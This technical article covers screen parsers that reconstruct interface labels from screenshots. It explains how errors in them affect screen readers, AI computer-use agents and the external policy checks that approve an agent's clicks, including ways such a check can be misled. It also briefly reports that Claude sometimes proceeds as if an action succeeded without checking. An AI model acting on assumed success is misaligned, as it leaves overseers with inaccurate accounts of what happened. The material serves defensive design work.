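# Reconstructing interface labels from screenshots when accessibility data is missing

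## What an interface description contains and why it matters when it is missing

A graphical interface shows people buttons, fields and icons as pixels, but other software needs data on which elements are on the screen, where each one is, what it does and whether it is switched on. Operating systems and browsers provide this data through an accessibility tree, a structured list of interface elements (role, name, state, position) that an application exposes to screen readers and other programs. Many applications fill in the list badly or leave parts of it empty. Screen parsers are meant to supply the missing data by turning a screenshot into a list of elements with positions and descriptions. This helps screen-reader users, AI agents that operate a computer and the programs that supervise those agents.

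Suppose an agent is editing someone's profile in a desktop application. Two buttons, "Save draft" and "Delete account", sit side by side near the bottom of the window. Each is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, with 10 pixels between them. The agent requests a left click at (560, 620). Before the click happens, a policy check, which is a program outside the agent, has to allow it, block it or ask a person about it. To decide, the program has to work out which button is at that point.

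Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the interface through which Claude models operate a desktop, describes a left click as a pair of pixel coordinates and, optionally, some modifier keys to hold down. The request has no field for the element, so it is little help in identifying what is being clicked. The model may add a sentence describing the intended action, but the check is there for cases where the click does not match that intention.

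OpenAI's guide for developers includes a small working check of this kind. The sample page shows a parcel notice with one control that the agent may press. The code fetches that control's rectangle from the page and blocks the click unless the coordinates fall inside it. It repeats the comparison immediately before clicking, in case the page has changed. The check works only if the page's own code identifies the control, because otherwise there is no rectangle to compare the coordinates with.

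### One button's entry

W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2*, a draft from the body that sets web standards, describes the accessibility tree as a parallel structure that the browser builds from the page. Windows has an equivalent for desktop programs, which Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview* lays out as a tree with the desktop at its root and every interface element somewhere beneath it. The entry for the dangerous button in the example would look roughly like this, with the default values from Microsoft's *Automation Element Property Identifiers* alongside:

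| Field | Entry for the button | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Delete account" | empty text |
| Role (ControlType) | button | custom |
| State (IsEnabled) | true | false |
| Position (BoundingRectangle) | left 510, top 600, width 100, height 40 | four zeros |
| Parent | the "Account" pane in the application's window | none: the tree itself supplies it |

An entry with nothing but defaults describes a nameless, disabled thing of no particular type and no size.

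Under Microsoft's rules, the name should match the label on the screen exactly. It should leave out the role, because many screen readers speak the name and role together and the listener would hear "button" twice. Where a picture replaces the text, the name should describe the function rather than the appearance. For example, the Windows Start button is named "Start" rather than described as a logo on a blue sphere.

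Other platforms use much the same fields. W3C's *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2* (2019) lists role, name, value and position among the descriptive properties that a browser passes on. For macOS, *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) lists name, role, description, value, position, size and children. It reports that a typical macOS screen has 192 elements in a tree seven levels deep, compared with about 22 elements and three levels on a phone.

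Microsoft warns that the rectangle in the position field can contain points that are not clickable, because the control has an irregular shape or because something else covers it. The field that marks an element as off-screen does not account for other windows covering the element. A policy check that only tests whether (560, 620) falls inside a rectangle can therefore pick an element underneath the one about to receive the click.

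Operating systems offer a more direct route, known as hit-testing. Microsoft provides a call that takes a point on the desktop and returns the element there, or an error if that element has already gone. Apple, in a guide it has since retired, describes the same operation as finding the deepest element in the hierarchy at a given point. On Windows, the answer can come from code on the application's side. According to Microsoft's *IRawElementProviderFragmentRoot::ElementProviderFromPoint method (uiautomationcore.h)*, the developer should make this code return the element that would receive mouse input at that point, but a careless or dishonest implementation can return something else.

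### Who writes the entry and who reads it

The application's developers write the interface description. For standard elements, the Windows framework fills in the Name field with almost no extra work from them, using the caption of an older-style button, the content of a newer one or the alternative text of a web image. They lose this help when they draw their own controls or use a toolkit with little accessibility support. *Screen Recognition* (Zhang, de Greef and colleagues, 2021), which describes a parser that Apple built for the iPhone, gives the example of Unity, a toolkit common in games. To make a Unity app usable without sight, its developers had to buy a plugin that imitates a screen reader or build a comparable experience from scratch.

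A native label is a name, role or state that the application itself exposes through the accessibility tree or a web page's code. Several kinds of software use these labels. Screen readers speak them aloud. Test scripts use them to find the control they have to press, and Microsoft's *Using UI Automation for Automated Testing* discusses the name and role for this purpose, along with a separate identifier that may change between releases. Agents use them too. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives a model both the accessibility tree of a web page and screenshots of it. The newest use is in policy checks. In a second sample from OpenAI, the agent receives a list in which each element has a role and a label, such as a button with the label "Create badge", and the approval code decides by named target instead of by coordinates, which is much easier to get right if the names are correct.

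### Existence, position, meaning and state

An element's entry can fail in four ways, and a parser that fixes one may not fix the others.

The most basic fault is an element with no entry at all, because there are no fields to correct. Applications that draw their whole interface on a canvas often have this problem. Playwright, a browser automation library, normally gives agents a text snapshot of the accessibility tree, but Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends screenshots for canvas applications and for custom widgets without accessibility markup. The tree can also contain entries for elements that aren't visible. Muryn and colleagues describe pop-ups that stay in the tree after they have disappeared, and covered elements that the tree still lists as visible. *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (Bishop, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows an Android screen for which a third of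 the text description, derived from the accessibility tree, refers to elements that aren't visible.

Layout glitches can also shift an element's box in the tree away from where the user sees the element. In the example, a shift of 110 pixels to the right would put the rectangle for "Save draft" exactly over the "Delete account" button. The check would then give the wrong answer even though every name and role was correct.

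An element's meaning includes its name and its role. Muryn and colleagues show a window of GitHub Desktop, a program for managing code, whose accessibility tree lists some buttons and headings as plain static text. This often happens when a developer builds a button from a generic component, such as a table cell, and attaches the click behaviour by hand. On the Android screen that Bishop and colleagues examined, a large photograph, a small heart icon and three clickable icons in the navigation bar are all described only as "image", so a reader of the description cannot tell which are controls and which are decoration.

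State is the easiest of the four to overlook. Clicking a switch named "Public profile" publishes the profile if the switch is off and hides it if the switch is on, so a check with the right name but the wrong state would get the effect backwards. In a screenshot, colour may be the only evidence of state. Zhang and colleagues identify the selected tab by finding the one whose tint differs from its neighbours, and they left detecting whether a control is enabled to future work. State also goes out of date faster than the rest of the entry. Playwright numbers the elements in each snapshot, and those numbers are valid only until the page changes.

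### Measuring a reconstruction

Researchers who test a parser usually have people draw boxes around the real elements and then compare the parser's boxes with theirs. They need a rule for when two boxes count as the same, and the usual one is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one of them covers

Suppose a parser reports a box for "Save draft" that is the right size but 40 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 60 × 40 = 2,400 square pixels, and the two boxes together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,400 = 5,600. The IoU is therefore 2,400 / 5,600 = 0.43. The common requirement is an IoU above 0.5, so the box counts as an error.

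On a whole screen with ten real elements, six text buttons and four icons, the parser might report twelve boxes, eight of which match a real element of the right type. Precision is the share of reported elements that are real, which is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of real elements that the parser reported, which is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 ÷ (0.67 + 0.80), or 73%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so covering the screen with boxes cannot produce a good F1.

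These three numbers depend on the confidence threshold above which the parser reports a box. A stricter threshold tends to raise precision and lower recall. Average precision summarises this trade-off across thresholds for one type of element. To calculate its simplest form, the researcher ranks the boxes by confidence, notes the precision so far at each correct box, counts zero for every element the parser missed, and averages these values over all the real elements. Suppose the five icon boxes on this screen, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision at the correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the parser missed one of the four icons, so average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.69. If the first four of the seven button boxes are right and the rest are wrong, right, wrong, with one of the six buttons missed, the same calculation gives 0.81. Mean average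 precision is the mean of these scores across element types, here about 0.75.

That last step gives every type the same weight, however rare it is. The iPhone test set of Zhang and colleagues contains 47,045 pieces of text and 119 ticked checkboxes, but each type contributes one thirteenth of the mean.

Zhang and colleagues also scored their parser on whether the centre of each reported box fell inside the real element. They used this test because when a screen-reader user double-taps an item, the phone sends the tap to the centre of its box, so a badly fitting box still works if its centre is inside the element. The misplaced "Save draft" box above passes because its centre is 40 pixels from the button's centre, and the button extends 50 pixels to either side.

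The centre test is looser than the IoU test because every box with IoU above 0.5 also passes the centre test. If the centre of the reported box lies outside the real element, the element covers at most half of that box, so IoU cannot exceed 0.5. Some boxes pass the centre test but fail the IoU test, as the example shows. On the same model and the same 5,002 screens, switching to the centre test raised mean average precision from 71.3% to 75.4%, and for page controls (the small indicators of which page is showing) from 65.4% to 87.3%. Studies also differ in their screens and in what they count as an element, so a gap of a few points between two papers may not reflect any difference between the parsers.

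Neither test suits a policy check well. IoU is a general measure of overlap borrowed from object detection. The centre test is designed for a program that starts with a box and must choose a point to press, whereas a policy check starts with a point and must find the box. For example, a parser might draw its "Save draft" box too wide, from 400 to 590 pixels across, and find no box for "Delete account". The real "Save draft" button runs from 400 to 500. The IoU is 100 ÷ 190 = 0.53 and the centre falls at 495, so the box passes both tests. But it also covers most of the neighbouring "Delete account" button, including the point (560, 620), so a check that looks up the agent's click there finds "Save draft".

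### Three uses of a label

A reconstructed label is a name, role or state inferred from a screenshot. A person can listen to it, an agent can use it to choose an action, and a check can use it to reach a decision. The same mistake has different consequences in each case.

For blind users, the worst error is usually an omission. If the parser misses a button, the screen reader can't announce it, and the user may never learn that it exists. Zhang and colleagues set their confidence thresholds with these users in mind. They noted that users of Switch Control, who step through a screen's elements with one or more switches, might prefer precision, because those who can see the screen will notice missed elements and lose time stopping at false ones. Precision also matters to blind users for some labels. If the parser wrongly marks an icon as clickable, the user hears "button", tries it, and nothing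 happens, whereas if it leaves a clickable icon unmarked, the user may still try it. Zhang and colleagues therefore held this label to 90% precision and accepted a recall of 73.6%.

An agent picks one element at a time, so most errors elsewhere on the screen do it no harm. The harmful errors are a wrong label or box on the element it picks, or a wrong label that hides the one it should have picked. Bishop and colleagues ran agents on emulated Android devices with PaLM 2, a Google language model now several generations old, and had annotators review 40 tasks. They found that 85% of actions went as commanded, while in the rest the agent did something it had not intended. An agent can often recover by looking at the next screen, provided the action can be undone, but Anthropic cautions that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking.

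A policy check has to decide before the click, so it can't use the next screen to find out what a control does. Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to place it before each individual action, since a model may send several at once and complete a multistep change within one turn. Google's *Computer use* describes a safety system that can mark a proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation, and a separate check can use the same three outcomes. A missing label is then an inconvenience, because the check can request confirmation when it can't identify the control at (560, 620). An unnecessary request on "Save draft" takes the user a few seconds. A harmless name on a harmful control is a more serious error, because the check would then allow the action without requesting confirmation.

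## How a screen parser turns pixels into labelled elements

To rebuild the entry for "Delete account" from a screenshot of the profile window, a screen parser has to find the boxes, read the text, discard duplicate boxes, name the icons, work out which elements respond to a click and which are switched on, and arrange the result. Most parsers chain together separate models and hand-written rules, so an element lost early on usually stays lost.

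Three parsers show the main choices. Screen Recognition, the iPhone parser by Zhang and colleagues, sends its output to the phone's screen reader. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a parser that Microsoft built for AI agents. Screen2AX, by Muryn and colleagues, rebuilds the accessibility tree of a macOS window for both screen readers and AI agents.

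| | Screen Recognition | OmniParser | Screen2AX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens for the detector | 77,637 from iPhone apps | 66,990 from web pages | 986 from macOS apps |
| Where the boxes came from | human annotators, helped by the app's own boxes | the page's code | the accessibility tree, corrected by hand |
| Detector | SSD with a small MobileNet network | YOLOv8 at first | YOLOv11 |
| Icon names | built-in classifier, 38 icon types | BLIP-2, later Florence-2 | BLIP |
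| On or off | detector types and colour rules | no separate step | no separate step |
| Structure | rules for groups and order | flat list | second detector for groups |

### Templates and edges

Screen readers were already recognising icons from pixels in the Windows 3.1 era. OutSpoken, an early screen reader, matched what was on the screen against a database of small images with spoken descriptions, and users could add their own labels. *Screen Parsing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) connects this technique to the later Sikuli, which let automation scripts find a button by its picture. Prefab, a research system from the same period as Sikuli, used templates to recognise the parts of an interface and changed how the interface behaved, for example by making targets easier to hit for people with motor impairments.

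A template works as long as every copy of a button looks like it. If a new theme or a rounder corner changes the button's appearance, someone has to make another template.

REMAUI, which turned screenshots into working interface code, needed no such library. Such systems look for sharp changes in colour, join them into outlines and treat the outlines as elements. REMAUI combined the result with OCR. Zhang and colleagues judged that edge detection works on simple interfaces but fails on photographs, gradients and complicated layouts. A button with a gradient may have no sharp edge where it ends, while a photograph has hundreds of edges that enclose nothing clickable.

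Muryn and colleagues compared a hand-built method with a trained detector on the same kind of screen. The hand-built method erased the text that OCR had found, then searched for patches that keep their shape as the brightness threshold changes. It located 37.8% of boxes correctly, while the trained detector located 65.4%. When they used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to classify the patches, a screen took 13 seconds instead of 0.2. This was only one baseline, built by researchers who were developing the alternative, but the gap is large and the reason for it is plausible. A trained detector learns the variety of real buttons from examples, so nobody has to write a rule for each variation.

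Some researchers tried to replace the separate stages with a single network. Pix2Code took in a screenshot and wrote out a description of the layout, but it gave only relative positions. Wu and colleagues explain that a similar system might output a list containing three buttons without indicating which buttons on the screen they are. A program that has to interpret a click at (560, 620) needs coordinates, which an object detector provides.

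### Finding the boxes

An object detector proposes many boxes, each with an element type and a confidence score. Training compares these boxes with the correct ones and adjusts the network to raise the confidence of good proposals and lower that of the rest. For the profile window, the detector might output a button at left 510, top 600, width 100, height 40, with confidence 0.9, along with many low-confidence boxes that a threshold removes.

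The quality of this stage depends heavily on the training examples. Zhang and colleagues had ten workers go through popular free iPhone apps by hand between December 2019 and February 2020, saving a screenshot and the app's own element data at each screen. Forty annotators then marked every visible element and gave it one of twelve types. The team left out games, apps that required a credit card or sensitive details such as a bank log-in, and screens that would take too long to annotate, such as those with more than 50 elements. The data therefore include few payment and banking screens, where a policy check would matter a good deal.

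All of an app's screens went into either the training set or the test set, so that the detector would be tested on unfamiliar designs. Otherwise it could have scored well by recognising an app it had seen in training.

The detector had to be fast and small enough to run on a phone. The team first tried Faster R-CNN, which is accurate but took more than a second per screen and used over 120 megabytes of memory. The final detector, a single-shot detector (SSD), takes about 10 milliseconds and uses 20 megabytes on an iPhone 11. It examines the image at several scales because an icon is much smaller than the objects most detectors are designed to find. The data contained 741,285 pieces of text but only 1,808 sliders, so the team gave rare types more weight in training.

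An early version of the detector failed on one of the twelve types, tabs. It reported almost anything at the bottom of the screen as a tab, even in apps with no tab bar, because it had learned where tabs usually are rather than what they look like. On a phone, it could easily have mislabelled "Save draft" and "Delete account" as tabs, since they sit near the bottom edge. The team dropped the type, trained the detector to find only the icon and the text, and used a later rule to combine them into tabs.

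Lu and colleagues used no annotators at this stage. They sampled 100,000 popular web addresses and copied the boxes of clickable regions from each page's DOM, the tree of elements that a browser builds from the page's code. They then trained a YOLOv8 detector, from the YOLO family of fast detectors, on 95% of the resulting 66,990 screenshots. This approach is cheap and can follow changes in design, but it covers only the web. Lu and colleagues still apply the detector to phones and desktops, and they report that it transferred well to phones.

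It is hard to tell which YOLO version a recent copy of OmniParser contains. Microsoft's model card for V2, the early 2025 version, and its product page, *OmniParser V2*, both name YOLOv8. *OmniParser icon_detect*, PlusMinus1's third-party conversion of the V2 weights for Apple computers, identifies the network as YOLO11m. PlusMinus1 had reason to look closely, because a conversion has to reproduce the network's layers. The model card refers readers to the 2024 paper for details and may have carried over the older name. The licence doesn't settle the question, because Ultralytics publishes both versions. In July 2026 Microsoft added a YOLOv9-E detector to the project, with instructions to download it from a proposed change that was still waiting for approval. Two studies that report results for OmniParser may well have used different detectors, so readers can compare them only if both studies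 name the weights they used.

Screen2AX has by far the smallest set of screens, but each is crowded, with about 45 boxes. Muryn and colleagues reduced the 52 macOS element types to five for the detector and left plain text to OCR. They merged checkboxes and radio buttons into the button type because both are often hard to tell apart from ordinary buttons. This makes detection easier, but the entry for a checkbox no longer shows that it can be checked or unchecked.

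### Reading the text and removing duplicates

OCR returns each run of text with its own box. In Screen Recognition, OCR takes up to half a second, far longer than the detector, but it finds small text and text on busy backgrounds that the detector misses. The parser adds any OCR text that doesn't overlap an existing box. It also uses text to fill other gaps, such as missing parts of a segmented control (a row of joined buttons, one of which is active). If the detector finds two parts and there is loose text on the same row, the parser treats that text as another part. This is safe on iPhones because in 99.1% of the screens in the data, all text on such a row belonged to the control.

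OCR supplies the whole name for many buttons. Three quarters of the buttons in the Screen2AX training data contain text, and the parser uses that text, such as "Delete account", as the description, so no model has to guess what the button means. However, the text takes precedence even when OCR has misread a picture. Muryn and colleagues show a Bluetooth icon that OCR read as an asterisk.

By this point the list usually contains several boxes for the same element. The standard remedy, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set IoU, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes. For example, the detector might output two boxes for "Delete account": a button with confidence 0.9 and a text field 5 pixels further right with confidence 0.5. The boxes share 95 × 40 = 3,800 square pixels and together cover 4,200, so their IoU is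 0.90 and non-maximum suppression deletes the text field.

Wu and colleagues delete one of two overlapping boxes when their IoU is above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues add a pass that compares boxes of different types that look alike, such as icon and picture, and set its limit at 0.8 because a large picture can properly contain a small icon. If the detector in the earlier example also drew the "Delete account" box correctly, neither limit would remove the overwide "Save draft" box, because the IoU of the two boxes is only 0.38. The point (560, 620) lies inside both, so a check that takes the first match could return either name.

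OmniParser has to merge the detector's boxes with those from OCR, and Lu and colleagues remove boxes with more than 90% overlap. They don't define overlap, and the definition affects which boxes remain. If the words "Delete account" fill 80 × 14 pixels inside the button, the IoU is 1,120 ÷ 4,000 = 0.28, so both boxes stay and the list has a piece of text and an unnamed button in the same place. Measured as a share of the smaller box, the overlap is 100%, and the parser removes one of the boxes. It then has to attach the text to the button, or it loses the best label it had.

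Text boxes also cause problems for links. In one failure that Lu and colleagues examined, the task was to click the word "MORE". OCR had drawn a single box around a longer stretch of text that included the word, so a click at the centre of the box would land outside the link. OCR finds lines of text but doesn't identify which words are clickable. For this reason, Lu and colleagues planned to combine the two detectors into one model.

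### Naming the icons

An icon without text needs a caption. Screen Recognition names icons with a classifier built into the iPhone, which recognizes 38 common icon types and leaves the rest unnamed. A model that writes free text can try to name any icon, even one it has no good basis for naming.

Lu and colleagues started from BLIP-2, an open model that describes images. Without further training, it described what an icon looked like, captioning the settings symbol "a grey and white image of a gear wheel". A program choosing an action needs to know what the icon does. The researchers therefore ran their detector over a set of screenshots, cropped out each box and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it showed an app icon. If so, GPT-4o wrote one sentence on the icon's probable function. If not, the crop stayed in the data, captioned as not an icon. After training for one pass through the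 7,185 pairs of crops and captions, BLIP-2 captioned the gear as "Settings."

The screenshots came from ScreenSpot, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the element an instruction refers to. Lu and colleagues also tested OmniParser on ScreenSpot, and they don't mention keeping the training and test screenshots separate. The captioner may have trained on the same icons it had to describe in the test, so the ScreenSpot results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar software than they appear.

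OmniParser V2 uses a new captioner, which *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Microsoft Research, 2025) describes as a lightweight version of Florence-2, Microsoft's image model, trained on icon descriptions. Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues report in *OmniParser V2* that the release was trained on more detection and caption data, and that smaller icon images cut processing time by 60%. Microsoft's model card lists an average processing time of 0.6 seconds per screen on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

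Muryn and colleagues trained BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, on 5,000 icons from a public collection, most of them from phones. They reasoned that icons look much alike across platforms. That holds for a bin or a plus sign, but desktop programs also have icons that phones rarely show. The model captioned a data storage icon "go to the previous" and an icon for creating a table "go to app". These wrong captions are fluent and ordinary, so they give a program no sign that the icons were unfamiliar to the model.

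Cropping also causes errors, because an icon's meaning often depends on the rest of the screen and the OmniParser captioner receives only the cropped icon. In another failure that Lu and colleagues describe, three dots in the upper right corner opened a menu of further information. The captioner described them as a loading indicator, which three dots can be elsewhere. Lu and colleagues suggest training a captioner that also receives the whole screen. A bin icon in the profile window would present the same problem, because the crop cannot show whether it deletes a photo or the whole account.

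### State and clickability

Screen Recognition determines a switch's state during detection. Zhang and colleagues made "toggle, selected" and "toggle, unselected" separate types, and did the same for checkboxes. The split improved detection because the two versions look so different, and it saved the memory that a second model would have needed.

For tabs, the parser takes the most common colour within each tab as its background and the next most common as its tint, then finds the tab whose tint differs from the rest. For segmented controls that use something other than colour, further rules check for a bar along the bottom or for the only segment that shows text. All of these rules depend on comparison, so they don't help with a control that has no neighbours.

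Neither the pipeline of Lu and colleagues nor that of Muryn and colleagues has a step for detecting whether a control is on. They could supply the position and name of the "Public profile" switch, but the agent or the check would have to get its state from the image some other way.

A parser can tell from the type alone that a text field or slider is interactive, but an icon may be a button or a decoration. Screen Recognition passes each icon's size, location and recognised type to a small decision-tree model, which estimates whether the icon actually responds to a tap rather than whether people expect it to. Earlier research had found that the two often differ. OmniParser's detector is trained on boxes that cover only regions users can act on. A November 2024 release also added a prediction of whether each element is interactive.

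### From a list to a tree

Screen-reader users move through elements one at a time, so a screen with many separate items is slow to navigate. Screen Recognition groups items using rules about distance. For example, it joins two lines of text if they overlap horizontally and the gap between them is smaller than the height of the shorter line. It attaches a caption to the picture above it if the gap is under 3% of the screen's height. It also turns a container and its contents into one item, named by joining the text of its parts. On 300 screens, this grouping reduced the average number of items per screen from about 22 to 12. Two of the researchers checked the 1,568 groups by hand and found 88 that combined unrelated elements, as well as 99 places where the rules missed a group.

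Grouping that helps a screen reader user can mislead a policy check. If the detector found a container around the two buttons in the profile window, the rules would produce a single item named "Save draft Delete account". The screen reader would still offer each button as a separate action within that item, if the parser had recognised the button as clickable. A policy check has to look up the individual button and ignore the group.

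Wu and colleagues replaced the rules with a model that predicts the whole tree. They borrowed the method from software that works out the grammar of a sentence. The model receives only the type and position of each element, from top to bottom, and keeps a stack of the groups it is currently working in. It builds the tree with three actions:

- Emit opens a new group and puts it on top of the stack.
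- Arc attaches an element to whatever is on top and then puts that element on the stack.
- Pop removes the top item.

For the profile window, Emit would open a group for the "Account" pane. Arc would then attach "Save draft", Pop would remove it from the stack, Arc would attach "Delete account", and two Pops would return to the window. A second, simpler model then uses the elements inside each group to label it as a toolbar, a list item and so on.

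The order of the two buttons does not affect the finished tree, but if the training data contain only one correct sequence, the model is not trained on the states it reaches by other routes, including through mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore accepted every action that could still lead to the right tree. On their iPhone screens, this raised the F1 score for links between elements from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.40 for the rules of Screen Recognition. The comparison is a little unfair to Screen Recognition, because Zhang and colleagues designed its rules for comfortable listening rather than for copying an app's internal tree. Even a perfect arrangement of the same detected boxes would have scored only 0.76, so much of the remaining error came from the detection stage.

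Muryn and colleagues detect groups with a second YOLOv11 model, which draws boxes around toolbars, side panels and other clusters in the screenshot. The parser then nests the elements inside these boxes. They had tried rules first but ended up with 15 settings that needed adjustment for each application. On their macOS screens, the trained model's groups overlapped the reference groups by 55% on average, against 24% for the rules. The training data had 19 types of group, which they merged into one, so the tree shows that some buttons belong together but not that they form a toolbar. OmniParser doesn't produce a tree. It gives each box a number that an agent can use to refer to it.

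The last step is to set the reading order, which matters to people who use screen readers. Screen Recognition does this with an algorithm from document scanning. The algorithm cuts the screen into bands wherever a horizontal line can cross without touching an element, cuts each band with vertical lines in the same way, and repeats until no cut is possible. In the profile window, the two buttons share a band, the 10-pixel gap separates them, and "Save draft" comes first. The resulting order exactly matched the one accessibility experts chose on 280 of 380 screens. Most of the serious errors came from incorrect grouping in an earlier step.

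### Native metadata in the training data

Native labels, faults included, are the cheapest source of training data, and all of these projects use them to some extent.

Some web pages contain buttons that their code doesn't identify as clickable, so the training data label them as background. When the detector proposes a box around one, the training procedure counts it as a false alarm and lowers the detector's confidence in elements that look similar. Occasional missing labels do little harm, because thousands of similar buttons are labelled correctly. But if developers routinely fail to mark the same kind of custom control as clickable, the detector learns to miss the controls that people need a parser to find.

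OmniParser's detector is the most exposed to this, since its boxes come from page code without human correction. Muryn and colleagues corrected their labels by hand and still describe the effect. In one application the native box for a button fits tightly around the text, while in another it includes the icon and the padding. For the "Delete account" button, the two boxes would have the IoU of 0.28 calculated above, so a detector that had learned one convention would count as wrong under the other. The native roles were inconsistent too. Muryn and colleagues attribute some of their detector's erratic behaviour to this noise, such as finding settings buttons only some of the time after a window switched to its light theme. Groups were worse because developers follow no common practice for them, and the trained model sometimes grouped similar things differently within a single window.

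Researchers can filter out bad examples, but this narrows the data. Wu and colleagues had 130,000 iPhone screens and kept only those on which at least 80% of the annotated elements had a counterpart in the app's native tree, which left about 40,000. The model therefore learned from well-described apps, although it is meant to help with badly described ones. An app that draws its own controls on a canvas, such as a game, would hardly ever pass the filter.

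The same labels are often used to score the parser. Wu and colleagues also tested on filtered screens, so their scores measure performance on the apps that need the model least. In the Screen2AX tests, a parser is marked wrong for finding a real button that is missing from the reference data, and marked right for repeating a wrong native role that the correctors missed. Muryn and colleagues acknowledge that their reference data may contain such errors.

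Screen Recognition depends least on native metadata, because its annotators marked everything they could see. Their tool suggested the app's own box where a suitable one existed, and they drew the rest by hand. This fills many of the gaps in the metadata, but it took forty people's work, and the dataset becomes outdated as designs change. The labels are also limited to what a person can judge from a picture. Annotators can't press an icon in a screenshot to find out whether it responds, and quality checks found that confusion between clickable and non-clickable elements was one of the two main errors.

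## How often native labels are missing or wrong

Researchers have found large gaps in native labels on phones, desktops and the web, but they have counted different things. One team counted iPhone screens with a missing element, another graded whole macOS applications, several looked for unlabeled image buttons on Android, and the largest web audit counts home pages with errors. A higher percentage in one study therefore doesn't mean that its platform is worse.

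### Elements missing from the tree

Zhang and colleagues compared the boxes their annotators drew on the 77,637 iPhone screens, from the winter of 2019–20, with the elements each app exposed to the phone's screen reader. On 59% of screens, at least one annotated element had no accessible match, with a mean of 5.3 and a median of 2 such elements per screen. Of the 4,068 apps, 94% had at least one such screen. This figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the sample contains about 19 screens per app and a single unmatched element on any of them was enough to count the app. Most seriously, 4% of screens exposed no elements at all, which would leave a policy check with nothing to look up.

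These figures depend on the rule for deciding that an annotated element has a match. The rule ignores exposed elements that fill the screen and sorts the rest by overlap:

- If an exposed element contains exactly one annotated element, the two match. "Contains" means that at least 85% of the annotated element's area lies inside.
- If no exposed element overlaps the annotated one, with an IoU of at least 5%, there is normally no match.
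- Further rules decide the cases in between. The team developed them on 150 screens and tested them on another 150.

The further rules make a match more likely. Suppose the tree for the profile window contained only "Save draft", with a box that ran 15 pixels into the "Delete account" button. The IoU between that box and "Delete account" would be 600 ÷ 8,400, or 7%. "Delete account" would then not count as a clear failure, although the tree has no entry for it. The rules also let a clickable element match one that the app exposes as not clickable, and they compare positions rather than names. A "Delete account" button exposed as nameless static text could therefore pass.

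Zhang and colleagues conclude that they may have undercounted the unmatched elements. Other errors inflate the count, because annotators marked decorative elements that a screen reader can safely skip, and a few apps provide their own substitute for the screen reader. Text made up 33% of the unmatched elements and pictures another 21%, so the 59% is not the share of screens with a missing button. OCR could recover much of the missing text.

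Muryn and colleagues (2025) had people grade macOS applications by looking at each application's native boxes drawn over its window. "Full" means every element on the screen is in the tree with a correct box, and smaller elements are in meaningful groups. "Partial" means some elements are present, but some boxes are wrong or groups are missing. "None" means the tree is empty or contains only the buttons that close, minimise and maximise the window.

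| Sample | None | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 popular free applications | 17.7% | 45.9% | 36.4% |
| 452 random applications | 32.7% | 37.8% | 29.4% |

The paper's introduction gives different figures for the random sample: 40% none, 27% partial and 33% full. The table is probably more reliable, because its percentages correspond to 148, 171 and 133 applications, which add up to 452. On either set of figures, about a third or more of the random applications expose only the window's own controls to a policy check.

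The graders didn't judge descriptions, so an application could be rated "full" even if every button had an empty name. Muryn and colleagues say that names, descriptions and values are frequently missing, so the table overstates accessibility for any program that needs to know what a button does. But the table is too strict for a policy check in one respect, because an application that lists every button correctly but doesn't group them is rated only "partial". A check can identify "Delete account" without knowing which toolbar it belongs to.

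### Buttons without a name

An image button can have the correct role and bounding box and still be useless to a program if its name is empty. Android's screen reader announces such a button as "Unlabeled, Button".

*Examining Image-Based Button Labeling for Accessibility in Android Apps through Large-Scale Analysis* (Ross, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studied clickable images, image buttons and floating action buttons in 5,753 free Android apps. More than 45% of the apps evaluated had no label on over 90% of their image-based elements, as summarized in *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Analysis of Missing Label Accessibility Failures in Android Apps* (Fok, Zhong and colleagues, 2022).

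Two years later, Ross, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested 9,999 apps in *An Epidemiology-inspired Large-scale Analysis of Android App Accessibility*. They found that 23% of the apps lacked descriptions for more than 90% of their image-based buttons, according to *Large scale analysis finds many mobile apps are inaccessible*, an article by CREATE at the University of Washington. The lower figure probably comes from differences in which apps and elements the two studies counted, not from progress, since both used Rico, a 2017 collection of Android screens. *Unblind Your Apps* (2020) reports that more than 77% of 10,408 apps had missing labels. This figure is higher partly because an app didn't have to lack labels on nearly all its buttons to be counted.

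Fok and colleagues ran an automated crawler through the most-downloaded free apps in each category of Google's store almost every month from December 2019 to March 2021. Their final dataset had 312 apps and 13 snapshots. They counted an image element as a failure if the screen reader would stop at it and neither it nor a linked element supplied a label. On average, 55.6% of image elements failed. The rate was 43.3% for ImageButton, Android's class for image buttons, and 61.2% for the more common ImageView, a class for displaying pictures that developers also use for buttons.

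These are shares of distinct elements, so an unlabeled "Back" arrow that appears on thirty screens counts once. An element counts as a failure even if only one of its appearances lacks a label. The share of buttons a user encounters that are unlabeled might therefore be higher or lower than 55.6%.

Failure rates differ sharply between apps. In the last snapshot, 19.7% of apps had no label on more than 95% of their image elements, while 21.4% had failures on fewer than 5%. A company that lets agents use only a few approved apps would learn more by testing those apps than by relying on the average failure rate. Popularity is a poor substitute for testing, because only apps with more than 500 million downloads had detectably lower failure rates, and Google made 18 of those 43 apps.

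The apps did not improve much over the 16 months. The failure rate for ImageButtons fell from 47.3% to 39.1%, but the rates for ImageViews and for the two classes together did not detectably change. New elements were as likely to lack a label as old ones.

Missing names can also affect screens whose own elements are well labelled. Fok and colleagues found that 8.8% of screens could be reached only through at least one nameless element. An agent that relied on the accessibility tree alone would have to guess at that step. If it had to ask a person about every nameless button, it would interrupt them on each trip to those screens.

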